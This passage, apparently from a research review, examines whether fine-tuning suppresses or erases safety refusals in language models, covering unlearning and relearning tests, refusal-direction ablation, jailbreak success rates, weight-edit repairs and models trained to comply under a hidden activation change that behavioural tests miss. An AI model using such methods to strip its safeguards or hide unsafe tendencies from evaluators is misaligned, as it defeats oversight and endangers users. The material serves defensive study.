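All of these results concern capabilities. A model without the ability to program could hardly acquire it from one example, so a quick recovery is good evidence that the ability was already there. A disposition can be much simpler. A model that can recognise harmful requests and write refusals may need only a few examples to start refusing those requests. Similarly, a few examples might be enough to make a model that can already write verse answer every question in rhyme, even if it had no such habit before.

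A low EDL may therefore show only that a model had the parts of a disposition, not that it had ever combined them. This is also the main doubt about GPT-4o's rapid re-alignment. The correct health advice may have acted as a new instruction to behave well instead of releasing an old tendency.

This test needs a control model, just as a restoration test does, but EDL quantifies the comparison. If the unsafe model relearns refusal with an EDL of 1 bit and the control needs 40 bits, something from the original safety training has probably survived. If both need about 1 bit, refusal is easy to teach from scratch, and the test can't show whether anything survived.

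The wording of answers and the mix of requests also affect the measurement more for refusals than for arithmetic. Most refusals begin similarly, so a model can greatly reduce its loss by learning the wording without learning when to use it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends scoring only the part of an answer that reflects the capability. For a safety disposition, that would be the choice between refusing and answering. If only 1 in 100 requests is harmful and training saves 1 bit on each of those, the average saving is 0.01 bits per request, so a large change in safety barely affects the average.

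### Facts that nobody could guess

Facts allow a stricter test than skills or dispositions, because some facts cannot be worked out from other knowledge. Researchers have used this to test machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model, such as private data or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) asked whether existing methods removed facts or only made them harder to access.

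They start with a definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a method had completely removed this fact, the weights it produced would have been no different, apart from random variation, had the true year been 1949. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the model's weights and U is the unlearning method. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other.

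Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, and retraining on the removed facts would teach them again. So Deeb and Roger divided the facts into five groups of 157, applied unlearning to all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of different events. If the model answered questions about the fifth group correctly, that information had to still be in its weights after unlearning.

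The researchers tried three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One trained the model to do worse on the facts, another disrupted the activations the facts produced, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, retraining restored accuracy on the held-out group to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing among four options already gives 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would be a score of 52.8%, which is still 79% of the original lead over guessing. Deeb and Roger concluded that the methods had mostly hidden the facts. To check that retraining on some facts didn't help with others, they repeated the procedure with invented people's birthdays on a model that had never learned them. It scored 31.2%, but that was the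 best of several runs, so some of the small lead over chance was probably luck.

Two of the three methods worked better on facts learned in fine-tuning. When the researchers first taught the model the birthdays and then tried to remove them, these methods brought the recovery rate below 35%, not far from guessing. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, a safety disposition might be easier to erase than a fact from pretraining, because it too comes largely from later training. But the comparison used only one set of birthdays, and the third method, which disrupts activations, left most of them recoverable.

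Deeb and Roger also created a case where they knew the facts had survived. They taught the model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some birthdays but not others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought the rest back to 83%. They acknowledge that a failure to recover would be harder to interpret. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might never expose the others.

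### When the control also recovers

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to tell whether unlearning removes what a network has learned or only hides it, without retraining, which takes time. They tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. The network had learned from ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled pictures, before the researchers fine-tuned it to sort pictures into ten classes. Each method had to make it forget one class, which was birds in the CIFAR-10 collection and gas pumps in ImageNette.

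The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that best identified the class in the original model, 20 for birds and 40 for gas pumps. Ablating these features reduced accuracy on the class by more than 80 percentage points and hardly affected the other nine. The researchers then ran the same picture through the original model and the unlearned one, and replaced each of these features in the unlearned model with

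u + α(o − u)

where u is the feature's value in the unlearned model, o is its value in the original and α is the strength of the change. The later layers of the unlearned model then produced an answer as usual. If it recognised the bird again, Jang and colleagues concluded that unlearning had suppressed the class without deleting it.

For seven of the models, the table shows the percentage of bird pictures classified correctly before the change and after it was made at one of three layers.

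| Method | Before | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without birds | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Training on random labels | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 96.3 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 38.5 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| CF-K | 12.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27.2 |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For 8 of the 12 methods, accuracy on the forgotten class rose above 80% at one or more layers in both collections. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that most unlearning is superficial.

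Jang and colleagues made the retrained model by fine-tuning the pretrained network on only the nine classes other than birds. It had never learned to classify birds in this task, so unlearning had nothing to suppress, yet it "recovered" from 0% to 99.6% at layer 9. This model is the closest the study has to a control, and it recovered as fully as most of the models that had once learned the class.

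There are two reasons for this. First, pretraining had already supplied the features. ImageNet-21K covers thousands of categories, including many kinds of bird, and a network that has learned them can represent a bird whether or not a later task requires it. Second, the test supplies the answer, because the values of o come from running the original model, which recognises the bird, on the same picture. The repair that Kabir and Tiganj tried on unsafe language models had the same weakness, because it copied its target from a model that still refused.

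The strength of the change makes this worse. Jang and colleagues say the altered features match those of the original model, but that is true only if α is 1, and they set it to 10. If a feature is 0.5 in the unlearned model and 2 in the original, the formula gives 0.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 15.5, nearly eight times the original value. A signal that strong might produce the right label even in a model that had kept very little.

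It is less clear how the retrained model's last layers could attach the right label to a class that was missing from their training on this task. Training on the other nine classes would have made these layers keep the "bird" output low when features of those classes were present. When the imported features overwhelm those features, "bird" may score highest because it is the output with the least evidence against it. This is a guess, but measuring how the same change affects pictures of other objects would help test it.

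Jang and colleagues instead conclude that even retraining only suppresses the class, because pretrained features persist, and they recommend methods that alter the intermediate layers directly. Their standard is reasonable if every trace of a class must be removed. But a network can have features that represent birds without having any tendency to answer "bird", just as a base model can recognise harm without being disposed to refuse.

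The low scores are also hard to interpret. EU-K's score stayed at 0%, which the researchers take as proof of deletion. But when a method resets layers to random weights and retrains them, the new layers won't necessarily use imported activations as the old ones did, so the features could still be there in a form that the test doesn't detect. And under CF-K, "restoring" the bird features at layer 8 reduced accuracy on birds from 12.2% to 0.1%, so the change can disrupt a model as well as repair it.

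Probes for unlearned text need the same kind of control. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to distinguish passages that a language model had memorised from similar passages that it hadn't, and tested them on new passages. Several unlearning methods stopped a model from reciting the text but left the probe's accuracy almost unchanged. However, a network with random weights, which had memorised nothing, produced more than half of the signal that the researchers had attributed to memorisation in the trained network (0.188 against 0.323, averaged over layers). Some training also reversed the probe's reading, so that it got nearly every label wrong. An auditor who saw only the low accuracy would report that the memory had gone, although flipping the probe's answers would reveal it.

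### The wording of the retraining examples

Forgotten information can return even when the retraining examples don't contain it. Earlier work attributed this to a shared topic. For example, training on general facts about Harry Potter brought back a passage from one of the novels. But in some of those comparisons, the more relevant collections of text were larger, so the model received more updates. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained on each collection for the same number of steps in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, most of the difference disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless Latin filler text restored the information about as well as text about the books.

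They then separated the effects of topic and wording, using a collection of questions about 200 invented authors. They made a model trained on all 200 unlearn ten of them, and tested whether it could still give those ten authors' full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the ten, such as where they were born. Another contained questions asking for the full names of different authors.

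Retraining on questions about other people's names brought back far more. In one test, a few updates on these questions revived the forgotten names, while even many updates on questions about the right authors revived none. This is surprising because the questions about the right authors often contained the names the model had to produce. The questions about other people's names did not, so the revived names must have come from the weights. Unlearning seems to have trained the model not to answer questions of a certain form, and retraining on that form reversed the effect.

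This is another reason not to treat relearning speed as a fixed property of a model. If Yoon and colleagues had used only the questions about the forgotten authors, they might have concluded that the names were gone. Developers can also use the effect to improve unlearning. When the researchers rephrased the material in many ways before removing it, the model forgot faster and was less likely to recover the names.

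A similar effect may explain why models that were trained on flawed code and then re-aligned could still misbehave when a prompt resembled that code. A test of whether refusal has survived should therefore include retraining examples in more than one style.

### Knowledge that was never there

A quick recovery is easier to interpret if we know how a model behaves when the information really is missing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove most documents about biology that could help someone develop a weapon. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models scored much lower than the others on questions about that subject, but about the same on unrelated questions.

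The researchers then retrained the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models that had received safeguards after pretraining. They also withstood training on unrelated encyclopedia articles, whereas the same training quickly undid circuit breaking. Those articles couldn't have taught the dangerous subject, so circuit breaking must have left much of the knowledge in place. Filtering also provides a baseline that relearning tests usually lack, because it shows how slowly a model of the same size acquires the knowledge when it starts without it.

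The baseline has limitations. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, although good training material might be expensive to collect. Their models were also small and weak by current standards. In addition, multiple-choice scores can rise without any gain in knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of their main test, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Deeb and Roger had used questions from the same collection, and some of the recovery they found on those may have come from similar shortcuts. But shortcuts can't easily explain their results on the dates of historical events, where every option is a year.

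Filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to use it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The prompt supplied what training had left out, as it does for a base model that refuses when its prompt describes a careful assistant.

Filtering has been much less successful against bad behaviour. Two other groups removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining data and then gave the models safety training. Some of these models were less robust to certain attacks than models pretrained on unfiltered data. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to help with a crime, but not to knowledge. A filter can keep out a scientific fact because it is precise and appears in relatively few documents, whereas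 a propensity doesn't depend on precise information and a model can assemble it from many ordinary sources.

### From facts to refusals

This difference limits what we can conclude about safety from research on unlearning, but the same methods are adequate for studying both. A relearning test of refusal still needs a control model, requests that were not in the retraining examples, and examples in several styles.

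Deeb and Roger could infer from held-out facts that a model still stored them, but the same inference doesn't work for behaviours such as refusal. If a model practises other dates and then correctly gives the year 1948, it must have stored that year somewhere. But a model that practises refusing requests about drugs and then refuses requests about weapons may have just learned a rule that covers both. Deeb and Roger excluded skills such as programming from their method for a similar reason, because practice on one problem helps with others. General dispositions have the same problem, and it is worse for good ones, since safety training is meant to make a few examples affect many situations.

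Some parts of a safety disposition depend on arbitrary choices that developers have to make, such as how much detail to give about a particular medicine or which of two similar fireworks questions to decline. A model could not work out most of these choices from a general idea of harm. Suppose a model has lost its refusals through fine-tuning, and researchers retrain it on a few plainly harmful requests that give no information about the borderline cases. If it then makes its original choices on those cases, while a control model with the same retraining makes different ones, the original choices must have survived in its weights. If it refuses the obvious cases but treats the borderline ones as the control does, it may only have learned to refuse again.

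## What each diagnosis implies for repair and testing

A small change may be enough to bring back a suppressed safety disposition, but the developer has to teach a missing one. If later training erased the disposition, the developer can teach it again or go back to a copy of the model saved before the disposition was lost.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Remove the interference | Dropping fine-tuning examples that weaken refusal | Some useful training data |
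| Suppressed | Strengthen the link from harm recognition to refusal | Editing the weights | Side effects on other answers |
| Suppressed | Add redundancy | Training several independent refusal mechanisms | More refusals of harmless requests |
| Missing | Train more broadly | Advice on ethical dilemmas, with reasons | Data and computing time |
| Erased | Retrain, or return to an earlier copy | Reinstating the model saved before fine-tuning | Skills learned since then |

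### Removing the interference

Developers can often control the fine-tuning data, though not what users write. Harmless-looking data can weaken refusal, and an ordinary content filter won't catch it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a filter that removes examples whose gradients (how training on them would change the model's weights) resemble those of unsafe responses. To handle about a million examples, it computes gradients only for the model's last four layers. The researchers used it to make SafeTulu, a version of the public training collection Tulu 3 without the 20% of examples whose gradients were most aligned with those of unsafe responses.

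Filtering the fine-tuning data may not be enough. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on small sets of harmless examples. The sets contained either the examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least, or a random selection. All of them damaged refusal to a similar degree. In the worst case, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised a model's rate of unsafe answers from almost zero to 85.7%. If even the least conflicting examples damage refusal, much of the interference may come from fine-tuning itself. But the two studies chose examples differently and worked at very different scales, so removing a fifth of a large collection could still help.

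Guo and colleagues also found signs of suppression. They converted the activations at each layer into token predictions to see whether the model favoured refusing or complying. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut unsafe answers by 50% without changing the weights. This drop is weaker evidence of suppression than the layer measurements, since even a base model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun.

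### Editing the weights

HARC strengthened the link between recognition and refusal by training the two signals to rise together. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, strengthen it without any training. Their method, SPECTRA, needs the original safe model and a copy that someone has fine-tuned for a field such as medicine. It takes the refusal direction r from the original and edits the weights in one layer of the copy. Where those weights used to produce the output h, they now produce

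h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r

Here α sets the strength of the edit, and Π keeps only the part of h that lies along the directions most active on harmful requests. Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8), α is 0.5 and Π keeps all of h. A projection of 2 onto r then rises to 3, while a projection of 0.2 rises to 0.3. The steering methods described earlier mostly apply the same shift to every request, but this edit amplifies the existing refusal signal, so it would add nothing if the fine-tuned model produced no signal along r.

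A successful SPECTRA edit is better evidence of suppression than most steering results. Kabir and Tiganj's repair copied a separate target for each request from a model that still refused. SPECTRA copies a single direction, so the fine-tuned model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones largely on its own. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after the edit, and the change in the refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary instructions, in percentage points.

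| Model and field | Attack that uses the weights | Attack written by another AI | Harmful questions from the field | Change in harmless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 31 → 6 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 66 → 43 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 62 → 47 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 36 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | +0.3 |
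| Gemma 2, finance | 66 → 1 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 | +1.3 |

The edit worked very well on Gemma but left the Llama law and finance models open to the first kind of attack. It did little damage to the models' specialist knowledge. The largest loss on a general test was in the Gemma finance model, whose score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from 91% to 86%. The small changes in the last column are impressive, since simply adding a refusal direction to the activations raised refusals of harmless requests by 94 points on average. But ordinary instructions are an easy test, because an over-cautious model would first refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. The researchers also had to tune the strength of the edit for each model.

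A repair can work without changing the part of the model that was damaged. In the medical Llama model, the signal along the refusal direction at the edited layer was about a quarter weaker than in the original model, but almost none of that loss came from the layer's own weights. Earlier layers were passing on a weaker signal, and the edit compensated for it. Guo and colleagues place the decisive change in the last layers, partly because copying activations there from one model to another switched the answer between refusal and compliance. This is weak evidence about where the damage began, because copying the final activations almost guarantees the other model's output.

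### Building several ways to refuse

A system fails closed if it denies access when part of it breaks, like a lock that stays shut when the power goes out. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) argues that current models fail open. Six kinds of jailbreak all weakened activity along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. Ablating that one direction made four models answer 60–92% of harmful requests.

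Their remedy is to train a model to refuse in several independent ways. Each of ten rounds has three steps:

1. Find a direction whose ablation stops the model from refusing.
2. Ablate it on harmful requests, together with every direction found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse under those conditions, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original's.

In the earlier example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) left (0.8, −0.6). A model in training would have to learn to refuse using only what was left. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so there is room to repeat this removal and relearning many times. The training data were 5,000 harmful requests, 4,500 ordinary ones and 200 that only sound harmful.

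| Model | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Alarming but harmless requests answered (%) | General accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2 → 1.0 | 72 → 46 | 58.5 → 57.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9 → 0.5 | 98 → 92 | 61.2 → 61.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9 → 1.1 | 98 → 88 | 61.2 → 60.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5 → 4.6 | 100 → 76 | 67.5 → 67.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5 → 1.1 | 94 → 96 | 68.4 → 68.0 |

The models became much harder to jailbreak and lost almost no accuracy, but most of them became more cautious. Coalson and Hong report that their models answered 88.5% of harmless requests on average, but that figure includes ordinary requests, which the models nearly always answered. On harmless requests that sound alarming, the average fell from 92% to 80%. The true drop may be larger, because the 50 test requests came from the same collection as the 200 used in training.

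The redundancy seems real. When the researchers ablated all ten directions in the trained Llama 3 model, it answered 1% of harmful requests. A comparison model, trained with only the newest direction ablated in each round, answered 97% with all ten ablated. But the main model had been trained to refuse without those ten directions. In a separate test that ablated one optimised refusal direction, it answered 17% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original model.

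A side experiment is one of the better restoration tests so far. An attack that rearranges a request's words succeeded 82% of the time against a Gemma model trained by another method, and reduced activity along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity cut the attack's success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same size, a control that most earlier restoration experiments lacked, left it at 80%. Suppression is therefore a likely diagnosis for this attack on this model, though only a test on harmless requests could rule out that restoring the activity makes the model more likely to refuse any request.

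### Broader training for a missing disposition

Giving a model redundant ways to refuse doesn't fill gaps in its training. After the fail-closed training, Llama 3 resisted ordinary jailbreaks best of the five models, but when an attacker supplied the opening of a harmful answer, it still gave harmful answers 83.5–87.5% of the time. The training had given it several ways to refuse at the start of an answer but apparently hadn't taught it to stop partway through. Coalson and Hong suggest that some models may need training specifically for that situation.

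Adding more examples of the failure is not always the right way to broaden training. Claude improved more from giving reasoned advice than from practising safe actions in dilemmas like the test. Developers can't list every situation an agent will meet, and *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* found that safe behaviour carries over to new tasks less readily than unsafe behaviour. Training therefore has to teach something that applies beyond its own examples, and the reasons in the advice may have done this.

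Before such training, a developer can try instructing the model to act safely. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that models' safety in text does not transfer to the actions they take with tools. Adding instructions that stressed safety helped all six models tested, and raised GPT-5.2's rate of safe tool use from 31% to 73%, so these models could act more safely than they did by default. However, as with Kabir and Tiganj's safety reflection, a model might obey such an instruction without any safety disposition of its own. The study also shows that a gap can stay hidden when a model rarely uses tools. Claude scored best with neutral instructions mainly because it used no tools in 74% of its interactions, compared with 7% for DeepSeek.

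### Retraining or going back

The surest way to repair erasure is to return to a copy of the model saved before the damage, because that copy is known to have had the disposition. But this also discards whatever the model has learned since. In one experiment in *Safety at One Shot*, a Llama 2 model scored 14.9 on writing database queries before fine-tuning and 99.4 afterwards. Going back to the original model would have restored its refusals but returned the score to 14.9.

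Other methods try to keep both. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, sort more than thirty of them into four groups:

| Method | What the developer needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the finished weights | Earlier copies of the model | A repaired model, in seconds |
| Repeat the fine-tuning with safeguards | The starting model and the fine-tuning data | A safer model, after hours of training |
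| Unlearn harmful behaviour | Examples of what to forget and what to keep | A retrained model |
| Steer the model as it runs | Access to its activations or predictions | No new model, only a modified way of running it |

One way to repair a model is to subtract the weights of an unaligned copy from those of an aligned one, then add the difference to the damaged model. The choice of method often depends on which models and data the developer still has. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model may have the fine-tuning data but no copy of the model from before safety training. It will also find little guidance on which method works best because, as Seth and colleagues point out, researchers typically test a new method on their own damaged model, with their own judge and their own versions of competing methods.

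Brief retraining is worth trying even when erasure seems likely. Fine-tuning had raised the Llama 2 model's attack success rate from 0% to 15.4%. Retraining on one safety example, chosen from 256 candidates, returned it to 0% while preserving the model's skill with database queries. This took 0.02 GPU hours (just over a minute), compared with 2.45 for the only other method in the comparison that reached 0%. The quick recovery doesn't show whether the disposition had been erased, but repairing the model doesn't require knowing that.

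### Making safety last

A developer who expects others to fine-tune a model can try to make its safety harder to erase. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested whether some kinds of safe response survive later training better than others. They trained three base models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, varying only the responses to the harmful requests. One version used stock refusals, another used answers from an existing chat model, and a third used responses that explained what was wrong with the particular request and redirected the user. They then fine-tuned every model on another 10,000 harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after this fine-tuning.

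| Model | Stock refusals | Chat model's answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

The models trained on explanations were the safest at both stages, but none of the models stayed safe, and part of the explanations' final lead was there from the start. In Qwen, harmful answers rose by 30 points with explanations and by 26 with stock refusals. The share of safe answers that survived may be a fairer measure. By that measure, explanations beat stock refusals on all three models, with 58% against 50% for Qwen, 33% against 18% for Mistral and 61% against 35% for Llama. The chat model's answers did better than explanations on Qwen, at 68%, and about as well on Mistral.

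Training on school mathematics gave a clearer result. The refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the Llama model trained on stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the model trained on explanations.

Zhang and colleagues think stock refusals are fragile because they depend so little on the request. A model learned them about as fast as it learned to answer every harmful request with the same unrelated sentence, which took roughly 100 steps. On a matched set of requests, the gradient for a stock refusal was eight times as large as for an explanation. A response so far from how the model normally writes may be as quick to overwrite as it is to learn. The shortness of stock refusals could also explain their fragility. The explanations for Llama averaged 117 words, which gave the model far more to learn from than a one-sentence refusal, and the gradient measurements can't separate the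 two effects.

The explanations reduced usefulness only slightly. The Llama model trained with them refused 9.6% of harmless but sensitive requests, compared with 9.2% for the model trained on stock refusals. The explanations also carried a small risk, because although fewer answers contained usable harmful detail overall, slightly more contained highly specific detail (5.2% against 4.0%).

Later training doesn't always do so much damage. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents handling legitimate tasks that carried some risk. The researchers trained them first for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gains survived. Avoiding side effects during a legitimate task may conflict less with helpfulness than refusing does.

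### When a diagnosis is worth having

Suppose a developer finds an unsafe behaviour and can repair it in two ways. The smaller repair takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 90% of the time if the safety disposition is suppressed, but only 10% if it is missing. Broad retraining takes 10 units and succeeds 80% of the time in either case. A failure that remains in the released model counts as a loss equal to 50 units of effort.

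Broad retraining has an expected total cost of 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20. If p is the probability of suppression, the cheap repair fails with probability 0.9 − 0.8p, so using it alone costs

1 + 50 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 46 − 40p

This is below 20 only if p is greater than 0.65. A developer who thinks the two diagnoses equally likely should therefore retrain, at a cost of 20. A developer who knew the diagnosis for certain would pay 6 if the disposition was suppressed and 20 if it was missing, or 13 on average. Knowing the diagnosis would save an average of 7, seven times the price of the cheap repair.

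Now suppose that the developer has held-out tests that always reveal whether a repair has failed. The developer can try the cheap repair and retrain only if it doesn't work, which costs

1 + 20 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 19 − 16p

This is less than 20 for any p. Even if the disposition is certainly missing, the cheap repair costs 1 and has a 10% chance of saving 20. The developer should therefore start with the cheap repair under either diagnosis, so there is no value in knowing which one is right.

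Most real tests are somewhere in between. The next table shows how likely suppression must be before it is better to try the easier repair first than to retrain immediately.

| Chance that tests reveal a failed repair | Suppression must be more likely than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 100% | Any probability will do |

These figures assume that the tests raise no false alarms and that a failed cheap repair doesn't make retraining less likely to succeed. They also leave out delay, which can matter. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026), a robotics study, replayed 386 blocked attempts by a two-armed robot. A simple check of the arms' positions selected the first correction, and if that failed, the robot applied two corrections together. This repaired 297 attempts, as many as knowing the true cause did. But knowing the cause repaired 289 at the first try, compared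 with 200 for the simple check.

An unsafe disposition can be harder to notice than a blocked robot arm because it may appear only on inputs that nobody has tried. A repair that takes little effort can also make the tests less reliable. For example, after Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on artificial dilemmas, its good results on them were a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

### Testing how close a model is to failure

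Tests that only observe a model can miss how fragile its safety is. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* by training copies of three small safety-trained models to refuse as usual, but to comply when a particular small change was made to their activations in a middle layer. The copies refused plain harmful requests at least as often as the originals. A probe trained on an original model to distinguish refusals from harmful answers worked almost as well on its copy.

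The researchers then searched for small internal changes that would make each model comply, without giving the search the direction used in training. To compare the models, they defined a Latent Vulnerability Score:

LVS = max(0, s − s′) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

Here s is the harmlessness rating of the model's normal answer, s′ is the rating after the change δ, and ‖δ‖ is the size of that change. If a change of size 4 lowers the rating from 3 to 1, the score is 2 / log 5, or about 1.24. If the same drop takes a change of size 20, the score is about 0.66. A model's score is the median over many requests.

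| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests, original | 0% | 2% | 13% |
| Harmful answers to plain requests, altered | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Harmful answers under internal attack, original | 3% | 9% | 48% |
| Harmful answers under internal attack, altered | 54% | 86% | 82% |
| Vulnerability score, original | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Vulnerability score, altered | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

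Random changes of matched size produced harmful answers no more than 12% of the time, so the altered models were not simply easy to disrupt. Harmful fine-tuning also broke the altered models within five steps, while the original models took 10 to 25.

Developers need to read the score alongside ordinary test results. An openly harmful model scores near zero because it has no safety left to lose. Qwen's scores are also low, although the internal attack worked on the original Qwen almost half the time. The separate rate of harmful answers is easier to interpret. After repairing a model, a developer could compare both measures with those of the original. If the repaired model refuses just as often but stops refusing after much smaller changes, the unsafe tendency is probably still there and only weakly suppressed.

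Nobody knows how often ordinary training produces models like these. Jiang and colleagues call their result an existence proof, and they found no large hidden weakness when they audited four released safety-trained models. Qwen2.5-7B came closest to having one. It complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a small push in the harmful direction and with 8 after a random push.

Internal tests can still help predict failures that users can trigger without access to the weights. An automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded on 52% of requests against the altered Llama model and 16% against the original, though it covered only 25 requests. More generally, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some attacks on weights or activations correlates with the success of held-out prompt attacks. Brief fine-tuning attacks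 could also give a cautious estimate of the danger. These tests are useful because nobody can try every prompt, so prompt tests alone give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave.

### Why not just train broadly?

A company that controls its model, has plenty of data and can test the result well can often sensibly skip the diagnosis and train broadly every time. In the decision example, retraining works equally well whether the disposition is suppressed or missing, and it may also close gaps that nobody has found. In the HARC study, ordinary refusal examples stopped most rewriting attacks on Llama even though it was unclear why the attacks worked.

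But broad training has side effects that the company may not notice. The same refusal examples made Llama refuse more harmless requests and made it more vulnerable to code attacks. A developer who knew the model failed to recognise harm in code would have chosen different examples. Smaller companies that fine-tune other people's models may also lack the data or computing time to repeat safety training after every change, while a weight edit or a single example requires very little of either.

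Diagnosis matters more when a model's weights are public, because the developer can't retrain copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone can fine-tune those copies or change their activations, so the developer needs to know before release how easily someone could suppress or erase the model's safety. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences built into alignment training largely fail. Broader refusal training is unlikely to solve this problem by itself. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data has held up better, because users can't restore knowledge the model never learned.
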